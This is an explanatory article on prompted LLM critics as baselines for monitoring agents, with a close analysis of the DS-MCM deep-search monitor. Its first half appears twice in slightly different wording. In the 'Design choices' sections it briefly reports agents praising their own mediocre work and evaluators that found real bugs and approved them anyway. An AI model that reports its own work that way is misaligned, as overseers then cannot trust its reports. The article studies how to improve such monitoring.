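# LLM-as-critic baselines: monitoring an agent's reasoning through prompted self-evaluation

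## What a prompted critic is and how monitors are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it work through a task in steps. At each step, the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads the result. The full record of a run, including the reasoning, actions and tool results, is called the trajectory.

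An agent can go wrong at any step, and later steps build on the mistake. A low-effort way to catch such errors is to have a language model read the work and judge it. A model that does this with plain instructions and no special training is called a prompted critic, or LLM-as-critic. When the critic and the agent are the same underlying model, as they often are, the practice is called self-evaluation, whether or not the two share a conversation. Researchers mostly use prompted critics as baselines. For example, *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its monitor of search agents with prompted self-evaluation.

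### The critic loop

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives a small worked example. An agent, which runs on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default, had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars in the United States. It could search the web, open pages and write files, and it had to support its claims with word-for-word quotes from at most six sources. It had a draft after 18 searches and page fetches.

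The critic was a fresh instance of the same model with the same tools. It received the draft and a rubric (a written list of criteria), but none of the agent's reasoning. The rubric set a standard for each of seven topics and required the critic to open every cited page, search for the quoted words and decide whether the passage supported the claim. The critic returned a verdict on each criterion, a tally and a short explanation of every failure. If the draft met all the criteria, the run ended. Otherwise, the agent received the explanations and tried again.

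The first draft failed on two topics. It discussed the fees that utilities charge for peak demand without giving a figure, and it cited a news article for the charging company EVgo's losses, although the rubric required the company's official filing with the US securities regulator. The second draft included the figure and a link to the regulator's site, but the critic opened the link and rejected it because the document was a press release attached to a filing. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the start. This is one run from a tutorial, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it fails. The loop can also end without approval. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the product's documentation, evaluation stops after three rounds by default and twenty at most, and the last draft is then left as it is.

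Other critics read the trajectory itself. The baseline judge in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), again Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a whole run and replies with 1 for success or 0 for failure, plus a sentence or two of justification. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use their critic partway through a run. The critic gets a copy of the agent's environment at that step and is instructed to set aside the original task, check the work so far and change nothing. It then writes a critique and a one-line verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", it adds code for a better next step, which the agent is instructed to run before doing anything else.

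A critic can also return a number. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model scores the trajectory so far at each step, on the idea that a rising score means progress and a flat one means trouble. The correlation between step order and score differed by only 0.08 between successful and failed runs of the same agent on the same task, so it is a fairly weak sign of failure.

### Design choices

The agent's own model is a convenient critic, but it may well miss the same errors as the agent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures "verifier gain", the improvement in accuracy from sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. The gain was smaller when models checked their own answers, or those of models in the same family, than when they checked another family's answers. Additional training for reasoning made this difference larger.

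A critic can run in the agent's own conversation or in a new one. In an engineering article on agents that build software over several hours, Anthropic reports that agents asked about their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. Moving the judgement to a separate evaluator reduced this leniency but did not remove it, and the author found the evaluator much easier to make sceptical than the agent itself. Early versions of the evaluator would find real bugs, reason that they did not matter much, and approve the work anyway. The author went through several rounds of reading logs and rewriting the prompt before finding the grading reasonable. The article is a practitioner's account and gives no counts for these observations.

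A critic can check an agent's work at every step or only at the end. Checking every step can stop an error before later steps depend on it, but each check requires a model call, and runs took 12 to 22% longer in experiments by Sun and colleagues. A critic at the end can review the complete record, but by then the agent may have sent an email or deleted a file. The best arrangement also changes as models improve. When Anthropic moved its software-building system from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it replaced a check after every stage with a single pass at the end. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks that the newer model handled reliably alone.

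A critic can spot a contradiction from text alone, but it needs tools to check whether a quotation appears on the cited page. Even a critic with tools may not use them. Nowicki and Bhat warn that the "default failure mode is a grader that approves everything". For example, if the rubric asks only whether the brief covers peak-demand fees, the critic can find a paragraph about them and pass the brief without opening a source. A rubric that requires the dollar figure makes this harder.

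### Why it serves as a baseline

A prompted critic needs no training, no labelled examples and no access to the inside of the model. Most alternatives need at least one of these. *SWE-Critix* (2026), for example, trains a verifier for coding agents. The verifier first learns from a small set of explanations, written by a stronger model, of how successful and failed attempts at the same problem differ. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for verdicts that match the results of software tests. Li and colleagues' monitor uses the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment), so it works only with models that expose them. Such methods are hard to justify if they can't outperform a prompted critic.

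The method grew out of work on self-refinement. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, applied the idea to agents. The model critiques its failed attempt and has that critique in its context on the next try. In CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, the model can use outside tools to produce the feedback. Later tests showed that self-correction without reliable feedback can make results worse.

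*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) measured answering, critiquing and correcting separately in 17 models. Vicuna-13b, a small model, flagged 22% of answers as wrong with one prompt but fewer than 5% when the prompt also asked for analysis. About 52% were actually wrong. Newer models are far more capable, but a prompted critic's baseline score still depends on the particular prompt used.

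### The premise that checking is easier

All this assumes that a model can recognise bad work on a task it could not do well itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for training agents from human judgements, explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. The usual argument is that checking a solution avoids the search needed to find one. Solving a sudoku means trying out possibilities, whereas checking a finished grid means reading its rows, columns and boxes once. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument but adds that where no exact check exists, the verifier's judgement of quality is approximate, so picking the outputs it rates highest raises the average without guaranteeing that any one of them is correct.

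There is decent evidence for the premise in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025) three models checked their own solutions to very hard problems step by step, and human annotators supplied the truth. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right when solving. (A critic that approved every step would score exactly the second figure, so beating it does show some discrimination.)

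The evidence is more mixed for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, as the premise predicts. But when the researchers retrained them on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed the old one too. A critic working from memory could therefore approve an outdated claim. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found smaller gains from checking on factual recall than on logic and mathematics.

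*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the idea that checking is easier than generating as a working premise of several current methods. It also cites a contrary result in which models were better at writing test oracles, the code that decides whether a program behaves correctly, than at telling which existing oracles were right. The paper separates judging an existing object from listing everything that should exist. For agents, the sudoku analogy seems weakest to me on this point, because a search agent often fails by never opening the page that mattered, and a critic can only notice the gap by repeating some of the search.

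## What a prompted critic is and how monitors are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it work through a task in steps. At each step, the model writes reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads the result. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the reasoning, actions and tool results.

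An agent can go wrong at any step, and later steps build on the mistake. A simple way to catch such errors is to use a prompted critic, or LLM-as-critic, which is a language model given plain instructions to judge the agent's work but no training for the task. The critic and the agent are often the same underlying model, in which case the practice is called self-evaluation, whether or not they share a conversation. Researchers use prompted critics mostly as baselines for other monitors. For example, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompted self-evaluation as the baseline for their monitor of search agents in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*.

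### The critic loop

Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give a small worked example in *Outcomes*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic. Their agent, which runs on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default, had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars in the United States. It could search the web, open pages and write files, and it had to support its claims with word-for-word quotes from at most six sources. It had a draft after 18 searches and page fetches.

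The critic was a fresh instance of the same model with the same tools. It received the draft and a rubric (a written list of criteria), but none of the agent's reasoning. The rubric set a standard for each of seven topics. Under the rubric, the critic also had to open every cited page, search for the quoted words and decide whether the passage supported the claim. The critic returned a verdict on each criterion, a tally and a short explanation of every failure. If the draft met all the criteria, the run ended. Otherwise, the agent received the explanations and tried again.

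The first draft failed on two topics. It discussed the fees that utilities charge for peak demand without giving a figure, and it cited a news article for the losses of the charging company EVgo, when the rubric required the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The second draft had the figure and a link to the regulator's site. The critic opened the link and rejected the source because it was a press release attached to a filing. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the start. This is one run from a tutorial, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it fails. The loop can also end without approval. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Define outcomes*, evaluation stops after three rounds by default and twenty at most, and the last draft is then left as it is.

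Other critics read the trajectory itself. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the baseline judge, again Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a whole run and replies with a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, plus a sentence or two of justification. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic in the middle of a run. The critic gets a copy of the agent's environment at that step and is instructed to drop the original task, check the work so far and change nothing. It then writes a critique and a one-line verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", it adds code for a better next step, which the agent is instructed to run before anything else.

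A critic can also return a number. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model scores the trajectory so far at each step, on the assumption that a rising score indicates progress and a flat one indicates trouble. The correlation between step order and score was a weak signal of failure, differing by only 0.08 between successful and failed runs of the same agent on the same task.

### Design choices

The agent's own model is the convenient critic, but it may well share the agent's blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures what it calls verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. The gain was smaller when models checked their own answers, or those of models in their own family, than when they checked another family's answers. Additional training for reasoning increased this difference.

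A critic can run in the agent's own conversation or in a new one. In an engineering article on agents that build software over several hours, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. Moving the judgement to a separate evaluator helped but did not eliminate the leniency. Early versions of the evaluator would find real bugs, reason that they did not matter much, and approve the work. The author found the grading reasonable only after several rounds of reading logs and rewriting the prompt, but also found a separate evaluator much easier to make sceptical than the agent itself. This is a practitioner's account and gives no counts.

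Critics also differ in when they run. A critic that runs at every step can stop an error before later steps depend on it, but each check requires a model call, and runs took 12 to 22% longer in Sun and colleagues' experiments. A critic that runs at the end can review the complete record, but by then the agent may have sent the email or deleted the file. The best timing also changes as models improve. When Anthropic moved its software-building system from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it replaced a check after every stage with a single pass at the end. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks that the newer model handled reliably alone.

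A critic without tools can spot a contradiction in the text, but it can't check whether a quotation appears on the cited page. Even a critic with tools may not use them. Nowicki and Bhat warn that the "default failure mode is a grader that approves everything". If the rubric requires only that the brief cover peak-demand fees, the critic can find a paragraph about them and pass the brief without opening a source. A rubric that requires the dollar figure makes this less likely.

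### Why it serves as a baseline

A prompted critic needs no training, no labelled examples and no access to the model's internals. Most rivals need at least one of these, which is hard to justify if they can't outperform a prompted critic. *SWE-Critix* (2026), for example, trains a verifier for coding agents. A stronger model first compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem and explains the difference in writing. The verifier learns from a small set of these explanations, then from reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts matching the results of software tests. Li and colleagues' monitor uses the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word), so it only works with models that expose them.

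The method comes from work on self-refinement. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises. Reflexion (Shinn et al.) applies this idea to agents by having the model critique a failed attempt and including that critique in its context for the next try. CRITIC (Gou et al.) lets the model use outside tools to produce the feedback. Later tests showed that self-correction without reliable feedback can make results worse.

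*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) measured answering, critiquing and correcting separately in 17 models. About 52% of the answers given to the small model Vicuna-13b to critique were wrong, but it flagged only 22% as wrong with one prompt and less than 5% when the prompt also asked for analysis. Newer models are far more capable, but a prompted-critic baseline still represents only one particular prompt.

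### The premise that checking is easier

All this assumes that a model can recognise flaws in work it could not have done well itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for training agents from human judgements, explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. The usual argument is that finding a solution requires search. Filling in a sudoku, for example, means trying out possibilities, whereas checking a finished grid means reading its rows, columns and boxes once. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument but adds that, where no exact check exists, the verifier can only judge quality approximately, so picking the outputs it prefers raises average quality without guaranteeing that any one of them is correct.

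There is decent evidence for the premise in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025) three models checked their own solutions to very hard problems step by step, and human annotators supplied the truth. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right when solving. (A critic that approved every step would score exactly the second figure, so beating it does show some discrimination.)

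The evidence is more mixed for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, as the premise predicts. But when the researchers retrained them on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed the old one as well. A critic relying on memory could approve an outdated claim in the same way. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* likewise found smaller gains from checking on factual recall than on logic and mathematics.

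*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the premise as a working assumption of several current methods, but cites a contrary result in which models were better at writing test oracles, the code that decides whether a program behaves correctly, than at telling which existing oracles were right. It also distinguishes judging an existing object from listing everything that should be there. The sudoku analogy is probably weakest for agents on this point, because a search agent often fails by never opening the page that mattered, and a critic may have to repeat some of the searching to notice the gap.

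### How monitors are scored

Suppose a critic gives every run a failure score between 0 and 1. Two failed runs get 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs get 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each failed run with each successful one makes four pairs, and the failed run has the higher score in three of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6). AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the fraction of pairs in which the failed run scores higher, here 0.75. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Some papers, including *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), rank runs by confidence in success instead and count the pairs in which the successful run ranks higher, which is equivalent.

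AUROC also works for critics that give only a pass-or-fail verdict. If a critic flags 30% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.05)/2, or 0.625. A critic that approves every run gets 0.5, even if 90% of the runs succeed and its accuracy is therefore 90%.

Only the order of the scores matters to AUROC, so halving every score changes nothing. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A critic is calibrated if, among all the runs to which it gives a 70% chance of success, 70% do succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the runs into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs:

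$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{stated}_b - \mathrm{actual}_b\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a critic gives ten runs a 90% chance of success and six succeed, then gives ten others a 50% chance and five succeed. The gaps between the stated and actual success rates are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE, their average, is 0.15. The critic is overconfident on the first group because the probability it stated is higher than the actual success rate.

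A critic can do well on either AUROC or ECE and badly on the other. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and a critic states a 95% chance of success for each of those and 90% for each run that fails. It rates every successful run above every failed one, so its AUROC is 1.0, yet half the runs fail even though it gives each at least a 90% chance of success. Its ECE is 0.475 if the two scores fall into separate bins and 0.425 if they share one (this dependence on binning is a known problem with ECE). Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that a constant can be perfectly calibrated. If 60% of runs succeed, a critic that always states 60% has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding which run to inspect.

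In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), one model answered 32 questions and then critiqued the 22 answers it had finished within a length limit, ten of which were correct. Its AUROC was 0.708, equivalent to scoring the correct answer higher in 85 of the 120 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.370. Lower is better, and stating the overall success rate every time would have scored 0.248. With 22 answers neither figure is precise, but they illustrate a pattern to look out for, in which a critic ranks answers fairly well but gives probabilities that are less accurate than always stating the overall success rate.

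Verbal confidence, a probability that the model states in words when asked, can also be too uniform to be useful for ranking. Li and colleagues found that the open model Gemma-4-31B stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

### Detecting a failure and fixing it

A critic that scores well on these measures can tell failing runs from successful ones, but acting on its warnings may not help. Researchers who study metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking, have long distinguished monitoring from control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models.

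Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested a simple form of control by asking 20 models, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Five of them, four of Google's Gemini models and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, including correct ones. Each model took the test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

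Correcting an agent can also make a run fail that would have succeeded. Suppose 70 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone. A critic flags 15 of the 30 failing runs and 10 of the 70 successful ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.68. If its warnings turn three of the flagged failures into successes and four of the flagged successes into failures, the agent finishes with 69 successes, one fewer than without the critic. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk that a run will fail from the benefit of intervening now rather than letting it continue.

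Li and colleagues measured the benefit of correcting an agent during a run. They took 1,864 trajectories from two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. At each step before the last, they inserted a correction and let the agent finish the run from there. They tried four kinds of correction, including the tool-using critic. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty signals from the agent's model identified failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But all four kinds of correction lowered the average score when inserted at a random step of a successful run, by as much as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

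Finding the mistake also did not show where to intervene. In the Gemma runs on AppWorld that a correction could still save, the first error, as judged in hindsight, was in the last third of the trajectory, but corrections helped most in the middle. Correcting the agent at a step judged wrong helped less than correcting it at a step judged right.

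## A prompted critic against an uncertainty-and-evidence monitor in deep search

A deep search agent answers hard factual questions by alternating between reasoning and web searches, often for dozens of steps. In January 2026 Sun and colleagues compared two ways of monitoring such agents. Their baseline, LLM-as-Critic, relies entirely on prompted self-evaluation, in which a model checks every step for errors and suggests corrections. Their own system, DS-MCM (Deep Search with Meta-Cognitive Monitoring), first calculates whether a step looks abnormal and only then prompts a language model for advice. DS-MCM scored higher than the critic with all three agents on all four benchmarks. However, it also used 500 earlier runs with known outcomes, which the critic did not have, so the result is harder to interpret.

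### How the fast monitor raises an alarm

DS-MCM has a fast monitor and a slow one, a division Sun and colleagues took from research on human metacognition. The fast monitor runs at every step and doesn't need a written critique.

The fast monitor compares the agent's uncertainty with the uncertainty of its evidence. If the pages an agent finds point in several directions, the agent should be uncertain, and if it is sure of itself, it may have overlooked some of them. A simpler monitor that treated any uncertainty in the model's reasoning as a sign of trouble would therefore work badly in search. The fast monitor measures both uncertainties as entropy, which describes how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability, 0.69 for two equally likely options and 1.10 for three.

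Searching entropy (SE) describes the evidence. Each search returns five documents. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. If $p_i$ is the share of the documents in cluster $i$, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Reasoning entropy (RE) describes the agent. At every position in its written reasoning, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The monitor keeps the $K$ likeliest candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy. RE is the average over all $T$ positions in the step:

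$$\mathrm{RE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Bigl(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{j,k}\ln q_{j,k}\Bigr)$$

Here $q_{j,k}$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $k$ at position $j$.

The monitor then needs to know how much reasoning entropy is normal for a given searching entropy. Sun and colleagues fit a straight line to steps from past successful runs, with a slope $a$ that cannot be negative:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RE}} = a\cdot\mathrm{SE} + b$$

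The residual, $\epsilon = \mathrm{RE} - \widehat{\mathrm{RE}}$, is the gap between the agent's actual reasoning entropy and the value on the line. The monitor raises an alarm if the gap, in either direction, exceeds twice the standard deviation of the residuals in successful runs.

In an example with invented numbers, $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.3$, and the alarm sounds when the gap exceeds 0.2 in either direction. The agent's reasoning entropy is 0.9. If four of the five documents fall in one cluster and the fifth in another, SE is 0.50 and the line predicts a reasoning entropy of 0.55. The gap is 0.35, so the alarm sounds because the agent is more uncertain than such uniform evidence warrants. If the documents instead split into clusters of two, two and one, SE is 1.05 and the prediction is about 0.83. The gap is then 0.07, and the alarm does not sound for the same reasoning. A very confident agent,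 with a reasoning entropy of 0.5, would set off the alarm on those scattered documents because its gap would be −0.33.

The calculation takes little compute, but it can be misleading. Searching entropy measures how varied the documents are, not whether they agree. Two pages that give different birth years for the same person would probably land in the same cluster, while two compatible pages about that person's childhood and career might not. Reasoning entropy is an average, so it can hide brief uncertainty. If an agent is split evenly between two names at one position in a 400-token step and is certain everywhere else, that position adds less than 0.002 to the average.

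The most serious failure the monitor misses is probably an agent that settles on a wrong answer early and then searches for support. The agent finds five similar pages and reasons about them confidently, so entropy is low on both measures. The monitor doesn't flag this because it matches the normal pattern.

False alarms are likely too. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about 4.6% of the steps in successful runs lie more than two standard deviations from the line. Tongyi-DeepResearch, one of the agents that Sun and colleagues used, made about 33 searches per question with a keyword search engine in *AgentIR* (2026), a study of search tools for such agents. Over 33 steps, a successful run would have 1.5 false alarms on average, and nearly four in five successful runs would have at least one if the steps were independent. Sun and colleagues report neither an alarm rate nor an AUROC for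 the fast monitor, so its accuracy as a detector is unknown.

### A critic with a memory

An alarm starts the slow monitor, which can still dismiss it. The slow monitor is a prompted critic with a memory of past cases.

Sun and colleagues built the memory from 500 trajectories on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find online. They labeled every step according to whether its run had ended in a correct answer, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write a lesson for each step. For steps from successful runs, they instructed it to describe what the agent did well, such as combining sources soundly. For steps from failed runs, they instructed it to diagnose the problem and suggest an improvement. Typical diagnoses were that the agent had gathered too little information, stopped too early or failed to verify something. They kept successes and failures in separate stores.

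When the fast monitor flags a step, the system retrieves the two most similar past steps from each store. The critic, a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, reads these four steps and the current one. If it finds an error, it writes a suggestion, which goes into the agent's context for the next step. Otherwise, the agent carries on as before.

Labeling every step with its run's outcome is crude. A failed run can contain 30 good searches and one bad inference, and all 31 steps would go into the failure store. Sun and colleagues defend this by arguing that poor habits tend to recur throughout a failed run. They also describe an optional extension in which the memory grows during use, with labels based on the monitor's own signals because the true outcomes are unknown. A confident mistake that raised no alarm could then enter the memory as a success and serve as an example for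 later runs.

One of the three agents in the experiments runs on the same Qwen3 model as the slow monitor, so with that agent DS-MCM is also a form of self-evaluation. It differs from the baseline in when the critic runs and what it reads.

### Scores on four benchmarks

Tongyi-DeepResearch and MiroThinker are open models built for deep search, and Qwen3-30B is a general-purpose model. The benchmarks were BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search a fixed collection of documents; BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard questions about the Chinese web; xbench-DeepSearch, a test of extended web research; and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

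| Agent and monitor | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch alone | 51 | 38 | 69 | 70.1 | 57.0 |
| with critic | 55 | 42 | 68 | 69.3 | 58.6 |
| with DS-MCM | 62 | 45 | 74 | 71.7 | 63.2 |
| MiroThinker alone | 21 | 31 | 62 | 63.8 | 44.5 |
| with critic | 24 | 30 | 64 | 63.0 | 45.2 |
| with DS-MCM | 26 | 34 | 68 | 69.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 5 | 21 | 42 | 40.9 | 27.2 |
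| with critic | 22 | 27 | 47 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| with DS-MCM | 29 | 35 | 53 | 47.2 | 41.1 |

The critic did little for the two specialised agents, whose averages rose by 1.6 and 0.7 points. It lowered the score in four of the twelve comparisons with the agent alone. The GAIA percentages all fit a set of 127 questions, and if that is the set's size, each of the four drops amounts to a single question. These four results are better described as no difference than as harm.

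Qwen3-30B gained far more from the critic, especially on BrowseComp-Plus, where its score rose from 5 to 22. This is probably because the agent had barely been searching. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a related model, Qwen3-32B. It made fewer than one search per question on average and got at most about 10% right, but got 83% right when they gave it all the relevant documents. When they set another model, gpt-oss-20B, to reason at greater length, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy rose from 13% to 35%. If Qwen3-30B also searched very little, a critic could help a great deal just by telling it to keep looking. A fixed instruction to search more might have done as well, but Sun and colleagues did not test one.

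Sun and colleagues also note that Tongyi-DeepResearch with DS-MCM averaged higher than several commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5 at 60.5. But they took the commercial scores from other publications, and those systems may have used different search tools. The choice of search tool matters a lot on these benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 56% on BrowseComp-Plus with a keyword search engine and 70% with an embedding-based one, a larger difference than the 11 points that DS-MCM added to Tongyi-DeepResearch.

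### How firm the differences are

To save money, Sun and colleagues used a random sample of 100 questions from each of the two BrowseComp benchmarks. They write that the full sets contain thousands of questions, but BrowseComp-Plus has 830 and, according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), BrowseComp-ZH has 289.

With 100 questions, a difference of a few points can easily be luck. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 62 questions correctly with DS-MCM and 55 with the critic. If only one of the two versions was correct on 20 of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so a gap of seven would not be conclusive.

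The paper nonetheless marks ten of DS-MCM's twelve scores as significant improvements under a permutation test with a threshold of 0.05. One is MiroThinker's rise from 31 to 34 on BrowseComp-ZH. A paired permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' results on each question and counts how often the swaps produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. For a gap of three questions, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 8, which occurs if the systems differ on just those three. Against the critic's score of 30, the gap is four questions and the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 16. Both are above the 0.05 threshold. Either the test used more data than one result per question, such as repeated runs, or the marking is wrong.

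DS-MCM beat the critic in all twelve comparisons, and this consistency is more convincing than any single score. Across the three agents combined, it got 15 or 16 more answers right on every benchmark, out of 300 (or 381 for GAIA, if it had 127 questions). The comparisons are not independent, because the agents answered the same questions, but a gap this regular is unlikely to be pure chance.

DS-MCM may have benefited from more tuning than the prompted critic. Sun and colleagues varied its alarm threshold, the number of past cases and the number of documents on BrowseComp-Plus. They found that a threshold of two standard deviations and two cases from each store worked best, and they used those settings for the main results. If they chose them on the same 100 questions, some of DS-MCM's lead on that benchmark comes from picking the best of several settings. They describe no similar search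 for a good critic prompt.

### Running time and human ratings

DS-MCM was also faster than the critic. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi-DeepResearch took 520 seconds per question without a monitor, 541 with DS-MCM and 581 with the critic. Across two agents and two benchmarks, DS-MCM added 3 to 7% to the running time, while the critic added 12 to 22%. DS-MCM adds less time because it calls the language model only after an alarm. These figures exclude the one-time work of producing 500 trajectories and having GPT-5.2 write lessons from them.

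To check whether the suggestions made sense, Sun and colleagues sampled 100 steps where the slow monitor had run and showed annotators the question, the history and the current state. Two people judged each suggestion, and it counted as correct only if both agreed. For Tongyi-DeepResearch, 69% of the critic's suggestions were correct on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 80% of DS-MCM's, and 65% were correct on GAIA, compared with 73%. For MiroThinker, the figures were 64% and 75% on BrowseComp-Plus, and 59% and 79% on GAIA.

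So even the better monitor's advice failed this test at least a fifth of the time. The study does not report whether the annotators knew which system wrote each suggestion. A reasonable suggestion may also fail to improve the run.

### How much the memory explains

DS-MCM differs from the baseline in its alarm, its memory, and possibly the model that writes the advice. To separate the effects of some of these differences, Sun and colleagues removed parts of the system and reran the agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The table gives correct answers out of 100 for each agent.

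| Version | Tongyi-DeepResearch | MiroThinker | Qwen3-30B | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 51 | 21 | 5 | 77 |
| Plain critic | 55 | 24 | 22 | 101 |
| DS-MCM without memory | 53 | 23 | 23 | 99 |
| DS-MCM without searching entropy | 57 | 24 | 25 | 106 |
| Full DS-MCM | 62 | 26 | 29 | 117 |

Without its memory, DS-MCM did about as well as the plain critic. This version still had the alarm that compares uncertainty with evidence, so the alarm alone did not make the agents more accurate than constant criticism did. The alarm may have saved time, since the critic ran only at flagged steps, but the paper gives no running times for this version.

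Much of the gain seems to depend on pairing the memory with a good trigger. The version without searching entropy kept the memory but raised alarms from reasoning entropy alone, and it got only five more answers right than the plain critic, compared with 16 for the full system. A poor trigger may waste advice on steps that were going well. But the differences are only 2 to 9 questions per agent, which a second run could easily change.

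The study doesn't compare DS-MCM with a plain critic that reads the same past cases at every step, which would settle the question. If that critic did as well as DS-MCM, the entropy calculation would only save time. Another useful test would trigger the slow monitor at random steps, as often as the real alarm does, to show whether the alarm's timing matters. A third would give the agent the lessons from past cases at the start, with no critic.

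DS-MCM had 500 trajectories with known outcomes and lessons from GPT-5.2, a stronger model than any of the agents. The plain critic had neither, which put it at a disadvantage that has little to do with prompting. DS-MCM can't be built without this material, because even the line that predicts reasoning entropy is fitted to runs known to have succeeded. An organisation that has the material could also put it in an ordinary critic's prompt.

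The 500 trajectories used to build the memory came from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from which BrowseComp-Plus also takes its questions. Sun and colleagues state that no question appeared in both the memory and the test, but lessons from such similar questions might still help more than lessons from elsewhere. To check this, they built a second memory from GAIA runs. With it, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 60 instead of 62 on BrowseComp-Plus, and MiroThinker scored 25 instead of 26. The lessons evidently transfer, at least between sets of questions that call for web research.

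### Whether the baseline critic approved too readily

The plain critic may have performed poorly because of self-confirmation, meaning that it accepted the reasoning it reviewed and found support for it instead of testing it. The study does not measure this. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the critic approved a step, approved a wrong step, or changed the agent's course. They also do not name the critic's model or give its prompt. The phrase "prompted self-evaluation" suggests the agent's own model, but the critic could equally be the Qwen3 model that DS-MCM used.

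Their own, different objection is that ordinary critics assess reasoning in isolation, without knowing how similar situations turned out. Even a perfectly sceptical critic could lack this information.

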